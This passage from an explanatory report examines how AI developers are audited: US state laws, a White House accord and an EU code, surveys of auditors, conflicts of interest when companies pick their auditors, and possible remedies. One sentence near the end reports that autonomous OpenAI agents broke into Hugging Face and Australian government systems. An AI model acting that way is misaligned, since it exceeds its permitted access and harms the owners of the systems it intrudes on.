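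There are two main exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also proceed without one if it started looking early for a qualified evaluator and could not find any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company selects the evaluator, and signing the code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can show their compliance in other ways. An evaluation under the code might reveal a dangerous ability that an Illinois audit would miss, because the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own procedures. The Illinois auditor might discover that managers had ignored a bad test result.

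### How the US measures compare

The two new California laws share a row here because they regulate the same auditors:

| Measure | Who selects the auditor | Criteria | Access | Publication | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Section 10 of the Act and the developer's own framework | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
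| California SB 53 | No audit required | The developer's own framework | No right for outside auditors | Framework and transparency reports | Civil penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | No guaranteed access, but auditors must report gaps | No duty to publish audit reports | The auditor can lose its official status or registration |
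| White House accord | The developer | The developer's internal standards, due in January 2027 | Left to the developer and auditor | Reports go to a board committee | No legal penalty |

The developer selects the auditor whenever an audit takes place. None of these measures creates a strictly independent audit, like those of the Netherlands Court of Audit. Illinois goes furthest, because a developer will no longer be able to refuse an audit altogether or keep the whole report private.

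### Different reviews under the same pledge

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in the Fortune opinion article *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord has a large gap because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality.

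Under the accord's four layers and the December dates, two companies could both say that they had hired an external auditor, even if their audits were very different. One might hire the consultancy that designed its safety controls, which spends two weeks reading documents about one public model and gives the board a favourable report. The other might hire a firm with which it has no other business, let it interview staff and test internal models for three months, and publish the results.

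State law would rule out only parts of the first review. In Illinois, the consultants would have to check everything in Section 10, and the company would have to publish a redacted report. Illinois does not clearly ban consultants from auditing controls they designed, but California will ban this from 2029 for audits of compliance with state law. No current measure would require the first company to let outsiders test its models for three months.

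Desai has a commercial interest in the argument, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and could gain customers from stricter requirements. But the evidence for the gap does not depend on Desai, since METR's reviews at Anthropic varied greatly in length and access within a single autumn. Reviews by six auditors at six companies could differ even more.

Desai's remedies deserve more scepticism than the criticism. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, clear statements of scope, and independent checks on the quality of their work, with accreditation where appropriate. Disclosure would help any reader and cost little. Accreditation could screen out incompetent firms, but it could exclude small nonprofits with rare technical skills if the requirements suited established assurance companies. Desai acknowledges that no single background qualifies someone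 to assess everything, since technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence.

The six companies could close much of the gap before any new law by agreeing to publish who audited them, what other business the auditor has with them, what the audit covered, what access the auditor had, and the main findings. They have already promised to meet regularly to set standards. However, each will have to comply with whatever definition of independence they agree on, so they have a reason to keep it loose.

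## Why independent audits remain rare

The laws and pledges of 2026 will lead to more audits of AI companies, but the companies will choose almost all the auditors. People who call AI audits rare may mean that organisations carry out few audits, that they publish few, or that few auditors are independent. Nobody knows how many audits take place, but there is better evidence that most stay unpublished and that most auditors depend in some way on the organisation they audit.

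### What researchers have counted

No complete count of AI audits seems to exist for any country. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that a UK government study in 2024 found 524 firms that supply AI assurance, 84 of them specialists. But assurance includes software and other services as well as audits, and the number of firms doesn't show how many audits they carry out. The 341 academic studies that Birhane and colleagues collected come from five years of selected computing conferences, and some are about auditing in general. There is rarely a public record of internal audits, so the true total could be large.

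Three studies asked auditors about their work. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or closely related work. They also surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and held ten interviews with leading figures. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries in 2022. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 audit tools.

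These studies describe the field up to about 2024, and no comparable survey of auditors seems to have appeared since. Most participants worked in North America or Europe, and the 2022 survey received only one response each from Africa, Asia and South America.

Few auditors publish their methods or results. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results. Several said that client agreements prevented them from sharing anything. The auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed wrote a technical report for almost every audit, but these reports were almost always for the client's own staff. Birhane and colleagues found that Luminos.Law, a law firm that offers AI audits, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential".

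Only 11 of the 56 auditors in the 2022 survey said they had worked as third parties. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviewed 58 documents on auditing AI as part of larger systems and found that nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach. Schiff and colleagues conclude that most external audits don't yet meet the usual standard of independence, and many of their interviewees doubted that their own work was "true" auditing. None of these samples is representative, but their findings are consistent.

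### Few laws require an audit

An audit costs money and may reveal problems, so a company that can avoid one often will. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that audits "won't happen until there's the right leverage" from regulators, lawsuits or threats to a company's reputation. In their survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure, and 75% said regulation of AI audits was absent or minimal. The auditors interviewed in 2022 said their clients' most common motive was regulation, followed by reputation.

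Voluntary promises have filled little of the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies' published safety policies. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised a yearly external audit of whether it followed its policy. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. OpenAI promised outside tests of its safeguards but no audit of whether it followed its policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI said little more than that they might involve outside experts.

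Legal duties have not produced many independent audits. New York City requires audits of hiring software but barely enforces the law. The EU requires the largest platforms to pay for an audit every year, but the platforms choose the auditor. A legal duty can increase the number of audits, but they are independent only if someone other than the audited company appoints the auditor.

### The audited company controls access

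In the 2022 survey, 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of independent ones lacked the data or technical access they needed, while none of the internal auditors did. These groups were small, but one would expect this pattern when the audited company decides what outsiders see. An auditor at a civil society group told Ojewale and colleagues that the auditors companies let in are "usually the people who are willing to say nice things".

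Companies also build most of the tools that give outsiders controlled access to data and models. Researchers who apply to use these tools may have to explain in advance what they plan to test, which gives the company time to prepare. One interviewee also complained that Reddit and Twitter had begun to charge for data that auditors used to get free, partly because AI developers were collecting it to train models.

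Sometimes a company can't provide access even if it wants to. Schiff and colleagues heard of clients that had no list of their models and didn't know where their data were. One auditor said clients were "nowhere near ready" for an audit because they had not yet organised how they managed AI.

Not every auditor wants inside access. One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that it can be "a trap" because it shows so little, and preferred to study the outputs that affect people. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that with more data or computing power, auditors may be able to do some important audits even when a company restricts access to its model. Auditing from outside works for a hiring tool or a news feed, but not for a model that a frontier developer uses only internally, because outsiders have no outputs to study.

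### The legal risk of finding a fault

Companies may fear an audit because they might have to repair any fault it finds, and because someone who sues them might obtain the report. Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed several people who had seen this fear. An audit lead at a social media company said colleagues did not want to examine their data because they would find a problem and have to fix it. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said company lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability".

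Not testing for bias protects a company less than these lawyers hope. Under a disparate impact rule, a company can be liable for a biased tool even if it never measured the bias, and US lenders knew that examiners would visit even if the lenders did no testing themselves. Fear of liability therefore discourages audits mainly where nobody else is likely to find the fault.

A company can also have its lawyers commission the audit and argue that the results are confidential legal advice, so legal risk is probably a better explanation for why so many audits are secret than for why companies don't do them.

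### Threats to uninvited researchers

Researchers who audit a system without the company's invitation often have to collect data automatically from its website or create fake accounts, and both can break the site's terms of service. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, makes some "unauthorised" access to computers a crime, and auditors worry that it covers their methods.

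In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its adverts with data that volunteers had donated. According to Ojewale and colleagues, it first suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backed down after the commission called that inaccurate. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action and that the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups.

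Prosecutions seem to be much rarer than the fear of them. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court ruled in 2020 that research into discrimination by algorithms did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*, but did not settle whether breaking a website's terms can ever be a crime. This uncertainty itself creates legal work. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that the amount needed to launch a single tool was "insane".

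The same journalist thought an exemption from the Act would help more than the EU's plan to require platforms to give researchers access, because platforms had always found ways to make such access useless. A blanket exemption would be hard to justify, since the methods used to expose a biased advert system can also be used to harvest personal data. Raji and colleagues suggest tying legal protection to professional standards, so that auditors who sold a company's information to its competitors, or handled private data carelessly, could lose their credentials. They want the protection to cover journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as universities, because these groups often ask questions that academics don't.

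### Vague criteria, scarce skills and cost

Without agreed criteria, an auditor can't say with authority that a system has failed, and the company can always dispute the measure. Only 7% of the auditors in the 2022 survey used a standardised framework and set of tools. Fewer than 5% of the 58 documents in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* referred to an established standard or certification. Schiff and colleagues also heard about unclear rules more often than any other difficulty. One auditor said that when clients asked for an expert opinion, the honest answer was "I don't know, regulators don't know".

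Auditors have plenty of guidance but lack criteria that are both precise and widely accepted. Tools for setting and managing standards were the largest category that Ojewale and colleagues found, and they included 75 statements of principle. However, Raji and colleagues cite accounting research suggesting that very detailed rules can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

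It is harder to tell whether there are too few qualified people. Most respondents to the 2022 survey had never taken part in an audit, although the researchers had contacted them because of their connection with the field. But the 524 British firms employed more than 12,500 people. There may be enough people who can check documents and calculate impact ratios, but too few who can examine a frontier model, and fewer still who don't work for an AI company or hope to. Public bodies are also short of them. A 2022 bill in the US Congress would have given the FTC 75 new posts for this work, but it did not pass.

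Auditors in the survey ranked cost and companies' reluctance to be audited at all as their two biggest barriers. An audit can take from a few weeks to more than a year. Much of that time goes on unglamorous work. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that 90% of the job was working out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant.

Cost is a weak excuse for a large company to forgo an independent audit. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American public companies spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules that Congress passed after the Enron scandal. They spend it because the law requires them to comply. Cost is a more serious obstacle for start-ups and for independent auditors, who have no client to pay them.

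### Findings that change nothing

In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about their needs, 28 said they lacked a commitment from the organisation to fix problems by a set date, and 23 said they lacked the power to require changes before launch. If audits change little, foundations have less reason to fund them and skilled people less reason to do them.

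A recommendation may be rejected in good faith, because auditors can be wrong or suggest a repair that isn't worth making. The survey can't show how often either happened. Auditors also put little effort into what happens after testing. Only two of the 390 tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued were for communicating results.

Some outside investigations have had large effects. Birhane and colleagues describe Foxglove, a British nonprofit law firm that helped end the use of two algorithms, one that graded school-leaving exams and one that sorted visa applications. Foxglove combined evidence with legal challenges and public campaigns. An independent auditor who only publishes a report depends on a court, a regulator or a newspaper to act on it.

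### Auditors paid by their clients

An auditor who earns $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the contract for five years puts $1 million at risk by writing a harsh report. A lenient report costs the auditor nothing unless somebody discovers the fault. Even an honest auditor may give such a client the benefit of the doubt.

Raji and colleagues collected evidence from other industries that auditors' financial ties to those they inspect affect the results. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose where to get an emissions test tend to avoid garages that have failed their cars. Garages with more opportunities to sell owners other products or services are also more likely to pass cars that exceed the emissions limit.

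Familiarity has a similar effect. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. The evidence that changing auditors regularly helps is mixed, because new auditors know the company less well.

None of this research concerned AI, and its findings are mixed. One study found that selling other services did not affect the quality of experts' reports on company takeovers. But emissions testers check cars against a fixed limit, while AI auditors often have to decide what the limit should be. That makes it easier for them to be lenient, so the problem is probably at least as bad in AI.

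### Remedies from other industries

Raji and colleagues compared 13 American audit and inspection systems, in fields from toys to nursing homes. In six of them, the audited company chooses and pays an outside auditor, who must be accredited. AI companies have generally been free to hire anyone. There is good evidence that training helps. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent. Accreditation can also exclude incompetent auditors, but accredited auditors still depend on the client's money.

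The paper therefore also proposes an oversight board modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit public companies. One study found that these inspections drove some of the worse auditors out of the market. A similar board for AI could define what an audit must cover, discipline auditors and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

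The most direct remedy is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. A regulator could assign an auditor to each company, or companies could pay into a common fund, as in the environmental trial. The regulator would need to know enough to choose well, which is difficult when only a few organisations can assess the most advanced models. An assigned auditor might also have ties to a competitor.

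Auditors would also need a right to the information. Companies object that this would expose their secrets, but all 13 systems give auditors some access to confidential material. NIST, the US standards institute, tests facial recognition through a special interface, so companies can submit their software without revealing how it works. Finally, a public register could hold at least a summary of every audit, so a company could not hide a bad result.

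Not everyone in the field supports these ideas. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to rank 13 possible regulations, they put a legal requirement for audits first and a central oversight body, accreditation of auditors and certification of AI systems last. Most respondents preferred several regulators that each know their own industry. Some also worried that lawmakers would define audits too early and too narrowly.

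Brundage and colleagues propose less drastic safeguards for auditors paid by frontier developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm in either direction. These rules would be easier to introduce than assigned auditors, but companies would still choose who audits them.

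Standards for auditors have made limited progress. In 2022 an audit lead told researchers that there were "literally no standards". In later interviews, Schiff and colleagues heard auditors mention dozens of laws, standards and frameworks, with some agreement on the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework. In 2025 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It doesn't cover auditors who test a particular model, and companies still pay their own certifiers. California's planned registry will list auditors without testing their competence.

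### When a weak audit is worse than none

A poor audit can do harm if people trust it, because a high score on one question can distract customers from a more important one. Clearview AI advertised that its facial recognition was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address how the company had obtained its photographs of faces, which had led to legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

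The label can also mislead when the work is respectable. Pymetrics, a hiring software company, promoted a Northeastern University study of its product as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several of its employees had co-authored it. Readers who saw only the label would have assumed that the auditors were more independent of the company than they were.

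A thorough internal review with the power to stop a project is worth more than an external audit that covers a few documents. In 2018 it emerged that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after its own staff found that it discriminated against women. An outsider would probably not have known that the tool existed unless Amazon had invited them to examine it.

Internal reviewers lose that advantage if managers don't want to listen. Raji and colleagues say that Google dismissed members of its AI ethics team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which were important to the company's plans. Full independence doesn't guarantee quality either. NIST tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. In 2019, after outside researchers had exposed such differences in commercial products, it reported that some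 systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white people.

### New demand in 2026

Pressure for outside audits has grown quickly this year. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* attributes part of it to lawsuits over harm from chatbots and to incidents in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Australian government websites. Cost hardly matters to the largest developers, and the Illinois law makes the lack of a legal duty a weaker explanation for why they are rarely audited. The White House accord also puts political pressure on them.

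Access has improved at some companies, but mostly on terms they set. Legal risk could discourage or encourage audits. The lawsuits give companies a new reason to avoid written evidence of faults, while California's SB 813 gives them a reason to seek a recognised audit. The new audit duties and pledges concern auditors whom companies hire, so they do not help researchers who test a product without permission.

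The shortage of skilled people is likely to worsen before it eases. Several companies are looking for auditors at the same time, and they also compete with those auditors for staff. Consultancies can expand faster than small nonprofits, so much of the new work may go to firms that know more about company procedures than about AI models. These firms will also start work before anyone has agreed on the audit criteria.

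The new contracts also increase the conflict of interest, because there are few buyers. If an audit firm loses a frontier developer as a client after a harsh report, only a handful of other developers can replace that client, and all of them can find out why the firm lost it.
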